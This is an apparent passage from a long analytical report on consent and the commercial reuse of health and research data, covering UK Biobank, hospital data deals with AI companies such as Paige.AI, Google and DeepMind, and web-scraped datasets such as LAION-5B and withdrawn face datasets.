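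Metcalf and Sadowski found that all of the insurers' projects aimed to build tools that assess disease risk, though they could not establish whether any insurer had received genetic data. Barn cites one project that aimed to predict chronic diseases from health records and data from wearable devices.

Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, called the article "extremely misleading" on the day it was published. He said all participants had agreed that approved researchers from "all types of academic and commercial organisations" could use their de-identified data for health-related research in the public interest. The government took a similar view. In *Medical Records*, a written answer to Parliament, Camrose (2023) said the assurance volunteers received had concerned identifiable data and still applied.

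UK Biobank has a strong case on the dates, since it had withdrawn the wider promise before most volunteers signed. It is less convincing when it reads "any individual's information" in the leaflets as information that identifies someone. The rest of the sentence gives that reading some support, because it also rules out access for the police, relatives and lawyers, who would usually be asking about a particular person. But the sentence does not include the word "identifiable", and approved users receive a separate record for each participant, without the name. A volunteer who was nervous about insurers would probably have understood that insurers would get no access. UK Biobank had good reason to expect this, because people who commented on its draft ethics framework had specifically raised research by the insurance industry.

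UK Biobank and its critics also disagree about whether insurers' research serves the public. UK Biobank argued that measuring disease risk more accurately clearly does, as does finding risky behaviour that people could avoid. Metcalf and Sadowski respond that insurers look for risks so that they can charge for them or refuse to cover them. They argue that removing names offers no protection, because an insurer can apply what it learns from volunteers to customers who never joined. They describe a study that used UK Biobank health records and motion data from wearable devices to predict Parkinson's disease up to seven years before diagnosis. An insurer that already collects data from its customers' smartwatches could use a similar model to raise their premiums.

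However, the Parkinson's example also shows the limits of barring insurers from the data, because an insurer can read the published paper. Rules on how insurers may treat their customers would protect more people. In Britain, an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers strictly limits the use of predictive genetic tests, except for high-value policies. The agreement does not protect customers in other countries, where many of the companies using UK Biobank's data operate.

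UK Biobank has sometimes treated an applicant's motives as relevant. It once stated in its published guidance that it was "virtually impossible" to see a tobacco company's application succeeding, even for a project on health. Insurers have no comparable record of distorting science, but UK Biobank could reasonably have explained to participants why it treated insurers differently from tobacco companies.

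### From a study of cognitive ability to embryo screening

Embryo screening is much further from anything in the leaflets, and the data reached it less directly. In 2015 the researcher Stephen Hsu obtained UK Biobank data to study the genetic basis of traits including height, body mass index and cognitive ability. He and his colleagues applied machine learning to data from almost all the volunteers, then published what they described as the first accurate genetic predictors of complex traits such as height, bone density and educational attainment.

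Such predictors are called polygenic scores. A single common genetic variant usually has a tiny effect on a trait, so researchers combine a large number of them. They study people whose genes and traits they already know and estimate a weight for each variant. To score someone new, they multiply each weight by the number of copies of the variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and add up the results:

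score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here w is the weight of a variant and x is the number of copies. Researchers need a very large group of volunteers to estimate the weights. After that, they need only the DNA of the person or embryo they want to score.

Hsu later co-founded Genomic Prediction, a US company that scores embryos during IVF. Barn reports that the company used to offer screening for variants associated with "intellectual disability". It now screens only for disease risk and considers height and cognitive ability too controversial. Another US company, Heliospect Genomics, obtained UK Biobank data as an approved user in 2023. Undercover investigators found that it claimed to have helped some parents choose future children using genetic predictions of intelligence. The company put the possible gain at "more than six IQ points".

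That figure is a company's sales claim, and it is uncertain how much either firm used UK Biobank data to develop its product. Barn says only that developers built the technology "in part" with the data. Scientists also dispute how well such scores work. Some ethicists, including Julian Savulescu, think that choosing embryos for intelligence could be beneficial, while Barn sees it as close to eugenics. For the question of consent, it may be enough that many volunteers would have wanted to know their data could be used this way.

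### Whether these uses break the terms of consent

Barn argues that the volunteers' consent may never have been valid, and that even if it was, UK Biobank broke the terms of that consent. The first argument draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that people always consent to an action under some description. If volunteers read about companies only in connection with new treatments, their consent does not extend to an insurer's risk analysis. UK Biobank offered further leaflets and a telephone line, but volunteers would have had to think of actuarial algorithms or embryo scores before they could ask about them.

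The accusation that the terms were broken rests on UK Biobank's stated purpose, which is to support research that improves the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and promotes health throughout society. UK Biobank also promised in its ethics framework to seek further consent for anything beyond the existing agreement. Barn thinks insurers' research arguably falls outside the stated purpose, and that screening embryos for intelligence plainly does. Barn does not object to profit itself, and accepts that scientists who use the collection may benefit commercially.

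UK Biobank can answer that it told volunteers companies might use their data, that promoting health is a broad aim, and that broad consent would be useless if it covered only the studies people could foresee. The law also largely supports UK Biobank. As Barn acknowledges, its legal basis for processing the data is legitimate and public interests rather than consent.

Barn has the better argument on insurers. Collins's phrase "all types of academic and commercial organisations" does not appear in either leaflet or on the consent form. The only reason the leaflets gave for allowing companies access was new treatments. UK Biobank could have avoided most of this dispute by adding one sentence about insurers.

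The argument is weaker for the work that began in 2015. UK Biobank gave the data to a research project, and the embryo screening came later and drew on what the researchers had learned. Volunteers had read that researchers would have to publish so that people could benefit, and UK Biobank cannot control who uses a published finding. If consent had to cover every later use of the knowledge, very little research would meet the requirement. Barn doubts that stricter ethical review would catch such uses in advance, and suggests restricting some research and warning participants about what might follow. But restricting a study of the genetics of cognition might also prevent findings that help to explain dementia.

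Heliospect's access is harder to defend. The company was an approved user, so the access committee had a chance to ask what it intended to sell. Barn raises a related concern about consumer DNA-testing firms. One of them, 23andMe, used the data twice in 2022 and later filed for bankruptcy, so tools it had developed using the volunteers' data could have gone to whoever bought the company.

### What participants say about consent

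Barn uses the documents volunteers received to infer what they understood. In *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025) asked some of them directly about consent. Their study began with a disagreement over tissue that NHS laboratories had kept after procedures such as biopsies. UK Biobank wanted to use it, and its ethics council asked the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, whether the original consent was enough. In an internal survey, about half of respondents had not realised that their medical records might include tissue. The regulator thought UK Biobank might need to ask volunteers for consent again.

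Between November 2022 and August 2023, the researchers held 12 focus groups with 94 participants, who generally did not want UK Biobank to ask for their consent again. Some had forgotten agreeing to share their medical records and did not mind. They thought repeated requests would be expensive, make consent a formality and drive people away by inconveniencing them. Most expected UK Biobank to decide which research was acceptable. One said of controversial studies, "leave it up to them, it's their job". Thompson and colleagues conclude that consent is the "opening act" of a relationship, which a biobank must then maintain by telling people who is using their contributions and how.

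This is a problem for Barn's argument about validity. Someone who knowingly leaves the decisions to UK Biobank has not been misled just because they couldn't list every use. But the groups discussed medical records and stored tissue, not insurers or embryo screening. The participants were probably among the more committed volunteers, and 90 of the 94 were white. Some of the researchers worked for UK Biobank, and a member of its staff attended every group to answer questions afterwards.

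The last group met about three months before the *Observer* published its article, which matters because one participant took comfort from not having noticed any scandal. Another was happy with access as long as an ethics committee reviewed its purpose, and wanted proper processes "rather than just blind trust". People who hand over decisions on those terms rely on the safeguards, so losing the independent council matters more to them than to someone who expects to approve each study.

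### Commercial use and medical benefits

In oral evidence on 21 April 2026 for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), Collins said that more than 70% of the world's large drug and biotechnology companies use UK Biobank's data, along with 500 small and medium-sized British firms. Industry has contributed about £250 million. Research on the data has led to nearly 20,000 papers and almost 1,000 patents. UK Biobank keeps no rights in the patents, a policy it adopted at the start to encourage people to use the collection.

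Lord Patel asked what patients had gained. Collins said engineers had used the volunteers' scans to automate the analysis of heart images. About 1,000 hospitals now use the method, which takes seconds instead of 15 to 20 minutes. British memory clinics use UK Biobank's brain-scanning methods to speed up diagnosis. Collins also said companies were testing new drugs, which he hoped would soon reach patients.

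Collins also said that the NHS was starting to use polygenic scores. One such score can identify the 10% of people whose risk of heart disease matches that of people with a well-known inherited cholesterol disorder. He was speaking for his own organisation, but these benefits are substantial. They complicate any proposal to restrict the research, because the scores used to advise middle-aged patients to consider statins are calculated in the same way as those used to rank embryos.

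The committee also heard evidence that biobanks can be open about commercial involvement without losing volunteers. Raghib Ali runs Our Future Health, a newer British biobank that has told people from the outset that the life sciences industry helps fund it. More than 2.75 million people had joined in about three and a half years. Ali said the vast majority of participants were satisfied with industry's role, but he was citing his own organisation's surveys, and people are more likely to welcome drug companies than insurers.

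UK Biobank lets companies and universities train AI models on its data, but they cannot take a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, off UK Biobank's computing platform. Collins explained that a model can memorise records, so anyone who took the weights might also take the data.

### The listings on Alibaba

Two days after that hearing, the government announced that sellers had advertised UK Biobank data online. This was a breach of contract, not licensed commercial use. The three listings appeared on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) says investigators linked all three to approved research projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the person who exported the data was not a registered researcher and had used a colleague's account.

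Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, though its investigators had little opportunity to check independently. *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* apologised to participants and said that UK Biobank had suspended the people and institutions involved. UK Biobank also closed its platform to all researchers while it improved security. The Health Research Authority began investigating whether there had been a serious breach of the ethics approval.

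Until 2024, approved researchers could download much of UK Biobank's data to their own computers, and their contracts required them to delete it when they finished. Most then had to work on UK Biobank's platform, but nobody checked whether the files they exported contained participants' records. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that researchers had repeatedly posted datasets by accident on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code. UK Biobank issued at least 80 legal notices to get them taken down. One file contained hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people.

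UK Biobank says that the data did not include names and that it has no evidence of anyone identifying a participant against their will. Rocher and Morley find this unconvincing, noting that the *Guardian* correctly identified one participant from two easily known facts.

In a letter on 3 June, Collins (2026) promised to carry out all the investigators' recommendations, which include checks on exported files. These measures should make theft harder, but they will not satisfy anyone who objects to insurers having access, because the insurers had permission.

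### What withdrawal cannot undo

Participants can leave UK Biobank at any time without giving a reason. They choose one of three levels:

- "No further contact" stops UK Biobank from contacting them, but it can still use their data and samples and collect new information from their health records.
- "No further access" also stops it collecting new information, but it can still use what it has.
- "No further use" stops researchers from using their existing data and samples in new work. UK Biobank destroys the samples and keeps the information only for audit.

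Even at the third level of withdrawal, UK Biobank warned volunteers that it might not be able to trace every remnant of a sample it had sent out. It also could not remove their data from completed analyses. For example, each volunteer's data slightly changes the weights in a polygenic score, and deleting the record afterwards leaves those weights unchanged. Researchers could estimate the weights again without that person's data, but other people would still have the published results and any products already built from them. Withdrawal also cannot change which embryo a couple has already chosen using the score.

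The right to withdraw is also of little use to people who don't know how their data is being used. UK Biobank lists projects publicly only after approving them, so participants would have to keep checking the list for any they disliked. The youngest participants are now in their mid-fifties and the oldest are close to ninety. Barn writes that only competent adults can withdraw, although the leaflet allows someone else to complete the form for a participant who is too ill. UK Biobank can keep using participants' data after they die.

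Few participants had asked to leave by June 2026, but that is weak evidence that they approve of how companies use their data. The investigators admitted that UK Biobank had taken too long to contact people about the listings, and said it still needed to get contact details for all participants. It now plans a service that can email or write to every participant on the same day. The expense of contacting half a million people was probably a large part of the original case for broad consent. Once the service is running, UK Biobank could tell participants when a new kind of company, such as an insurer, has applied, and give them time to withdraw before the company receives anything.

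## Patient slides and records supplied to AI companies

UK Biobank's volunteers knew they were joining a research project, whereas hospital patients come for treatment, and the hospital keeps the slides and records that result. Between 2015 and 2018, three large hospitals supplied this material to technology companies. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York licensed de-identified slides to a start-up, and the University of Chicago shared records with Google for research. The Royal Free in London gave identifiable records to DeepMind, Google's AI company, for what it called direct care. The consent rules differ for de-identified material, research and direct care, but in all three cases it seems no one asked patients about the company before it got the data.

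### How HIPAA de-identification works

HIPAA restricts what US hospitals can do with health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to do so. Once a hospital has de-identified a record, HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer restricts its use or disclosure. The hospital can share the record for research, or for any other purpose, without asking the patient. HHS describes two ways to de-identify records in its guidance:

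- Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, most geographic detail below the level of a state, and every date more precise than a year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.
- Under "expert determination", a person with statistical expertise concludes that the recipient is very unlikely to be able to identify anyone, even with other information reasonably available to it, and documents why. The hospital may then be able to keep details that the first method would remove.

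HHS accepts that the remaining risk is "not zero" under either method.

A hospital can also share a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can include exact dates, towns and ZIP codes. HIPAA still protects this information. The hospital may share it only for research, public health or its own operations, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact patients. Fully de-identified data need no such agreement, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

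### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue on slides. In February 2018, a new company, Paige.AI, announced that it had exclusive rights to the 25 million slides in Memorial Sloan Kettering's archive. *Paige.AI Lands $25 Million Series A Financing and 25 Million Slides*, a report on the launch, described the archive as a "de-identified data set".

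The company's three founders were David Klimstra, who chaired the hospital's pathology department; Thomas Fuchs, who ran its computational laboratory; and Norman Selby, who sat on the executive committee of the hospital's board. All three held shares, and three other board members invested. The hospital received about 9% of the company. It had not sought an independent valuation of the archive or invited competing bids, according to ProPublica's *Sloan Kettering Cozy Deal With Start-Up Paige.AI Ignites New Uproar*.

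As a US charity, Memorial Sloan Kettering must be able to show that it did not give insiders its assets for less than they were worth. Marcus Owens, who used to run the tax agency's division for exempt organisations, saw a "cascading series of conflicts". Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, replied that board members had invested only because outsiders would not: "We were desperate." He said investors had helped set the value of the licence, a law firm had approved the deal, and board members with a stake had to stay out of decisions about the company. However, Klimstra told colleagues that Google had twice asked for access to the slides and been refused. Beattie said there had never been serious talks.

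The hospital's pathologists objected most strongly. Some had learned of the deal online. They thought it unfair that the founders had received shares in a company that depended on 60 years of their department's work. They also questioned the use of patients' data for profit without patients' knowledge. At a tense meeting in September 2018, Klimstra told them that an institutional review board had approved the project, and that if patients had not agreed to share their results, the hospital would remove all personal health information from their images and notes.

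According to Gregory Raskin, the hospital's vice president of technology development, 30 to 40% of patients typically do not consent. Some may never have signed a form. But even if a patient refused, the hospital could still give her slides to the company after removing her name. HIPAA allows this, though few people would expect it when they decline to share their data.

After reporters began asking questions, Klimstra said he would give up his shares, but Paige kept its access to the data. The chief operating officer said the hospital could have communicated better. KFF Health News' *Sloan Kettering Pivots Away From Highlighting Artificial Intelligence In Fundraising Campaign* reports that the hospital also shifted the focus of an annual fund-raising campaign, originally called "Harnessing Big Data", away from AI.

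Paige did produce useful tools. HMP Global Learning Network's *$81M Acquisition Signals Push Toward Scalable Oncology AI* reports that regulators in the US and Europe cleared several of them, including some that help diagnose prostate cancer. One was the first AI pathology application the FDA had cleared, according to Tempus (2025), a US health data company. In August 2025, Tempus announced that it was buying Paige for $81.25 million, mostly in shares. Tempus wanted Paige's dataset as well as its tools. The dataset contains almost 7 million digitised slides with linked clinical and molecular data, which Fierce Healthcare's *Tempus claims AI pathology developer Paige in $81M deal* describes as licensed from Memorial Sloan Kettering. Tempus plans to use it to help build what it says will be the largest cancer foundation model, a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

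If the hospital still held 9% when Tempus bought the company, its stake was worth about $7.3 million, but later investment had probably diluted that stake. This gives some support to Beattie's claim that the venture was risky, and suggests that the insiders did not make a fortune. It does not show how much the slides would have sold for in an open sale in 2018. A second company was now using the patients' slides. In its announcement, Tempus said that the data carried no patient identifiers, but did not mention consent.

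### The University of Chicago and Google

The University of Chicago signed an agreement with Google in December 2016 to supply the records of every adult its hospital had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. The two organisations wanted to train models to predict events such as readmission to hospital. They announced the partnership in May 2017 and published a study in early 2018 that used records from Chicago and from the University of California, San Francisco. The Chicago records, unlike the Californian ones, included dates of service and doctors' free-text notes.

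Matt Dinerstein stayed in the Chicago hospital twice in June 2015. Each time, he signed an admission form agreeing that the hospital could use and share his medical information for minimal-risk research approved by its review board. The form stated that such research might have commercial value and that he would receive none of it. In a separate privacy notice, the hospital promised to obtain written permission "for the sale of your medical information". The hospital did not sign its agreement with Google until 18 months after his stays, so neither document could have mentioned the company.

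Dinerstein sued in 2019 on behalf of all the patients. He argued that the university had broken its contract with him, misled consumers and invaded his privacy, and that Google had induced the breach and unjustly profited. He also argued that removing names did little to protect him from Google. His phone had Google apps that tracked his location, so the company could in theory match his movements around the hospital to the dates in a record, though he did not allege that it had done this.

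In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found much of the contract claim plausible. HIPAA allowed the university to share the records for research because they appeared to qualify as a limited data set and an ethics board had approved the study. But even for research, HIPAA requires a hospital to get a patient's written permission before selling protected information, unless it charges no more than the cost of preparing and sending it. The university had received a perpetual licence to use Google's trained models and their predictions for its own non-commercial research, and Pallmeyer thought this counted as payment because the rule covers indirect and in-kind payment. Dinerstein had therefore plausibly alleged a sale that broke both the university's promise to follow federal law and its promise in the privacy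 notice.

He lost anyway, because Illinois law required him to show that the breach had cost him money. Pallmeyer rejected his argument that he had overpaid for treatment that was supposed to include privacy. She also rejected his claim to a royalty, because he had no recognised property right in the information. The privacy claim failed because Illinois courts had not recognised a right to sue for breach of medical confidentiality, and she declined to create one. The Lacks estate's claim for unjust enrichment had survived in Maryland, but in Illinois such a claim depends on the other wrongs alleged, so his failed too.

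Three years later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Dinerstein v. Google* for a different reason. To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent. The judges decided that Dinerstein had no such injury. He hadn't plausibly alleged that the university had anonymised the records badly, and Google had promised in the agreement not to identify anyone. They held that neither a broken contract nor the other side's gain is by itself a concrete injury.

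The appeals court therefore never decided whether the university had sold the records. Its reasoning about the risk to patients depends heavily on Google keeping its word. That is a fair assumption, since Google has a great deal to lose, but patients have no practical way to check it. Garmisa (2024) reports in a legal newspaper that by April 2024, federal trial judges in New York and Washington, D.C. had rejected the court's view of contracts. A patient suing elsewhere might therefore get further than Dinerstein did, though she would still have to show what remedy her state's law provides for the breach.

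### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The Royal Free agreed in September 2015 to give DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million people who had attended its hospitals or had blood tests in its laboratories in the previous five years. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury. The hospital sent the stored records in October 2015, and a live feed continued until September 2017. The records identified the patients, and some included clinicians' typed notes. None of the patients knew about the transfer at the time, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024).

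The hospital justified sharing the records as direct care, not research. British doctors may share a patient's records with others treating that patient, because the patient's consent is implied. Someone who goes to hospital with chest pain expects the cardiologist to see the blood results. An app that warns a doctor about one of her own patients fits this idea reasonably well, and it can't work without data that identifies the patient.

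DeepMind designed its Streams app with made-up data, then used real patient records to check that it was safe and effective. Google said these tests involved 200 to 300 patients. Lawyers for the patients argued that DeepMind had used all 1.6 million records, and the court did not need to decide who was right. On Google's figure, DeepMind tested the app on fewer than one in 5,000 of the patients whose records it received, and the rest got no care from the tests.

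The contract also allowed Google and DeepMind to use the data for purposes beyond direct care. In November 2015 an NHS ethics committee approved a separate project to predict kidney injury with machine learning, though the companies said they never pursued it. In January 2016 DeepMind and the hospital signed a five-year memorandum on future "research and associated enterprise activities". The partners were therefore planning research and commercial work while describing Streams as care.

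The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, announced its decision in *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) in July 2017. It found that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998 and that the safety testing was not direct care. The hospital had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the safety testing, according to the regulator's statement in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). DeepMind publicly accepted that it had got things wrong.

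The regulator did not impose a fine. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, doubts that it could have, because a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The hospital signed an undertaking to change its practices, and Streams could go on using the data. The hospital then hired solicitors to audit the app, and they concluded in 2018 that testing it could count as an aspect of direct care, so the hospital had not breached confidentiality. The National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on patient information, disagreed. The guardian's position is more convincing, because consent implied from a visit to hospital can hardly extend to helping a company finish its product.

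### Why Prismall lost

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. He first relied on data protection law, but dropped that case after the UK Supreme Court blocked a similar mass claim against Google over tracking iPhone users. He then brought a new claim for misuse of private information. To succeed, each patient must show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, and the intrusion must be sufficiently serious. A court then weighs that expectation against the defendant's interests.

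English law allows one person to represent a group only if everyone in it has "the same interest". Both sides agreed that every patient therefore needed a realistic chance of winning, so the judges had to consider the weakest claim that anyone in the group might have. They imagined a patient who went to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learned that it was only bruised, and posted about it all on social media. Since that patient could not reasonably expect privacy in what the record contained, the claim failed for everyone. The High Court struck it out in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal in December 2024.

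Google's lawyers argued that patients sometimes publicise their own treatment, citing a newspaper interview in which Prismall discussed his liver transplant to encourage organ donation. The appeal judges called this "not an attractive" argument from a company that had used patients' data commercially without their knowledge. They also stressed that they had not decided whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if brought in time. But few people would pay lawyers to pursue a modest sum over one hospital visit, so the decision leaves most of the 1.6 million patients without a practical remedy.

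The Royal Free got a working app, Streams. It began using the app on patients in February 2017, stopped using it to detect kidney injury in about November 2019, and had abandoned it altogether by the end of January 2023, nearly two years before the decision in Prismall's appeal.

### How the legal description affected patients

HIPAA's rules depend mainly on what information the records contain, though a patient might reasonably care more about whether the hospital received shares for them than about whether they included dates. If the University of Chicago had removed the dates and any remaining identifiers, HIPAA would no longer have protected the records as a limited data set. The university's promise about sales would probably not have applied either, because its privacy notice defined "medical information" as the kind HIPAA protects. Memorial Sloan Kettering could take shares in exchange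 for slides because it described them as de-identified. If it had supplied a limited data set instead, on Pallmeyer's reading it would have needed each patient's written permission.

In the British case, the regulator asked what the data were for. This approach gave patients more protection in principle, because removing a few details from the records would not have turned product testing into care. But it also gave the Royal Free a strong reason to describe the work as care, which would have required no separate permission. The hospital did not use another lawful route, section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which provides for sharing confidential records without consent in specific circumstances. In an application, the hospital would at least have had to explain, before sending anything, why a test on a few hundred patients needed the records of 1.6 million.

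## Research datasets in commercial AI models

Researchers who publish a dataset online don't choose who uses it, unlike Memorial Sloan Kettering, the University of Chicago and the Royal Free, which each chose a company and signed a contract with it. Anyone who downloads the dataset can copy it, alter it and train a product on it, and the researchers may never find out. The people affected are mostly photographers, writers and people who happen to appear in pictures, and few of them have ever dealt with the researchers.

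### How a research dataset reaches a product

Usually, a university or nonprofit first builds a dataset from material it collects from the web. It may rely on a copyright exception for research, or publish the dataset on terms that forbid commercial use. Other people then copy the dataset to new sites, clean it, add labels or split it into subsets, and the original terms often get lost. Someone trains a general model on one of these versions. Eventually a company puts that model into a product, or trains its own model on the same data.

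The best-known example is LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs from the Hamburg nonprofit LAION (Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network). Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained how LAION built it in a press release, which the picture agencies' trade body CEPIC published in English as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). LAION took web addresses and captions from an existing US dataset, downloaded the images in the second half of 2021, and used software to check whether each caption matched its image. It discarded the poor matches and published the addresses and captions of the rest. The dataset contains no images, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download them from the websites that host them.

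In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator it had developed with the start-up Runway and researchers in Munich, using LAION's data. DeviantArt, an online community for artists, then built a subscription service, DreamUp, on it. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), a US lawsuit against these three companies and the hosting site Hugging Face, quotes LAION's paper as saying the dataset "should only be used for academic research purposes". EVOX, which licenses photographs of cars, also alleges that Stability funded LAION-5B largely to get enough images to train Stable Diffusion.

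DeviantArt's DreamUp shows how hard it can be to trace training data into a commercial product. According to EVOX, DeviantArt's chief technology officer said the company had not further trained Stable Diffusion, the model DreamUp uses. If so, DeviantArt may never have downloaded any of the billions of training images, although EVOX alleges that it must have. DeviantArt could still charge for a system that someone else had built from those images.

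### The "data laundering" charge

The writer and technologist Andy Baio called this practice "data laundering" in *AI Data Laundering*, a September 2022 post on his site. He argued that technology companies routinely left data collection and training to universities and nonprofits, which helped the companies avoid accountability and possible legal liability. One of his examples was Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta had just announced. Meta had trained it partly on WebVid, a set of more than 10 million captioned clips that Oxford University researchers had taken from the stock-footage company Shutterstock. The researchers had relied on Britain's copyright exception for non-commercial research. Baio made the same complaint about Stable Diffusion, because Stability AI had supported the nonprofit and academic work behind the model and was already selling access to it.

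The charge of "laundering" fits Stable Diffusion better than Make-A-Video, which Meta presented as research and was not selling at the time. The word also implies that the material becomes legally clean, which is doubtful because a company that copies pictures to train its own model has to justify those copies itself. The practical advantages for the company are clearer, since by the time a photographer finds her work in a dataset, the organisation that selected it may have little money, and the company can say it used what was publicly available.

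Baio's charge also implies an intention that outsiders can rarely prove. Many researchers want companies to use their data, and LAION's stated goal is to make large datasets and models available to the general public. Companies also sometimes pass on research datasets. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) summarises a lawsuit in which authors allege that NVIDIA gave its customers tools for downloading The Pile, a text dataset containing the plaintiffs' books.

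### Face datasets after withdrawal

In 2014 a team at Duke University in North Carolina recorded people on campus with eight cameras to make DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people from one camera to another. The team distributed it openly to researchers in the US, Europe and China without the consent of the people recorded, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers build and use datasets. Duke later said that the team had filmed outdoors and put the footage on an open website, both departures from the plan its ethics board had approved. The board had therefore not reviewed the release that let companies and foreign laboratories use the dataset.

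In 2016, Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, gathered from the web. It included journalists and academics, although its name suggests celebrities. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba and the Chinese surveillance suppliers SenseTime and Megvii had cited the dataset in papers. Microsoft withdrew it that year, and a Duke University team took down its own dataset on June 2.

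University of Washington researchers built the MegaFace dataset from pictures posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on set conditions. The dataset covered nearly 700,000 people, including children. Users had to agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that Google, Tencent and SenseTime were among those that had tested algorithms on it. The companies would have learned from these tests which of their systems worked best, which is commercially valuable. But the testing doesn't prove that any of them broke the terms, because a company can run such a test without putting the data into a product.

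Withdrawing a dataset does not necessarily end its use. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or an older face dataset. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), they found that DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, which had both been withdrawn, were still widely available on file-sharing sites and in derived versions, and that researchers had used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawal. During the pandemic, some people added masks to the faces to improve facial recognition, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Derived versions like these may lose the warnings that came with the original.

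*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites earlier research that found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. Its own search in December 2022 found only four. That search used the dataset's name, so it could easily have missed renamed versions, and it could not cover companies' private code. A company that trained a face recogniser on the dataset in 2018 also no longer needs the photographs. A regulator can sometimes order the company to delete the model, but must first discover what data the company used to train it.

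### Licences that nobody can enforce or find

Many datasets of people come with terms that limit them to non-commercial research. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) points out that the creators can't enforce such terms once other people hold copies. UK Biobank knew which institutions had its data and could suspend them, but the creators of an open dataset often don't know who has it.

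Even a developer who wants to obey a dataset's licence terms may struggle to find them. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and that more than 50% of the licences the sites did list were wrong. In *Can I use this publicly available dataset to build commercial AI software?* (2021), Gopi Krishnan Rajbahadur and colleagues studied six widely used image datasets and found that using five of them commercially risked breaching the licence.

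These figures make accidental breaches quite plausible, especially at small companies. Large developers have less excuse, because they can pay someone to trace a dataset to its source, as Longpre's team did for well over a thousand datasets. Even a correct licence can only pass on rights that the dataset's creator had. LAION told users that it did not own the copyright in the images or text, so it could not have licensed the images even if it had wanted companies to use them.

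### The two European exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), written by an adviser to the EU's highest court, quotes the directive's definition of such mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data" in digital form to generate information, such as patterns or correlations. Both exceptions allow copying without the copyright owner's permission, provided the person copying has lawful access to the work.

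Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. Copyright owners can't opt out of Article 3. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works for any purpose unless the owner has reserved their rights. For online works, German law requires this reservation to be machine-readable.

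Suppose a photographer posts her pictures with a valid reservation. A company may not copy them for mining under Article 4, but a university may copy them under Article 3. If the university could pass its rights to the company, the photographer's reservation would have no practical effect. At least in Europe, the main legal question behind Baio's charge is whether a company can benefit in this way.

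### The Hamburg rulings on LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for downloading a preview of one of his pictures from a stock agency's website. The agency prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) reports that the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024, applying Germany's version of Article 3. The court leaned towards treating the agency's notice as a valid reservation, which would have prevented LAION from relying on Article 4.

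Kneschke appealed and lost again in December 2025, this time under both exceptions. *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains the judges' reasoning. They did not think the agency's notice was machine-readable, because it was in ordinary language and Kneschke had not shown that widely available software could reliably interpret such notices in 2021. He argued that tools like ChatGPT can now read them, but the judges considered only what was available when LAION downloaded the picture. A developer who ignored the same notice today might therefore lose.

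The judges also agreed that LAION was doing research. They regarded building a dataset with a new filtering method as itself applied research, and said that LAION did not become commercial just because companies later used the results. They did not think outside money was enough to make it commercial either. LAION had accepted computing power and a payment of $5,000 for access to data, and some of its members worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI, but Kneschke had not proved that any company had a "decisive influence" over it.

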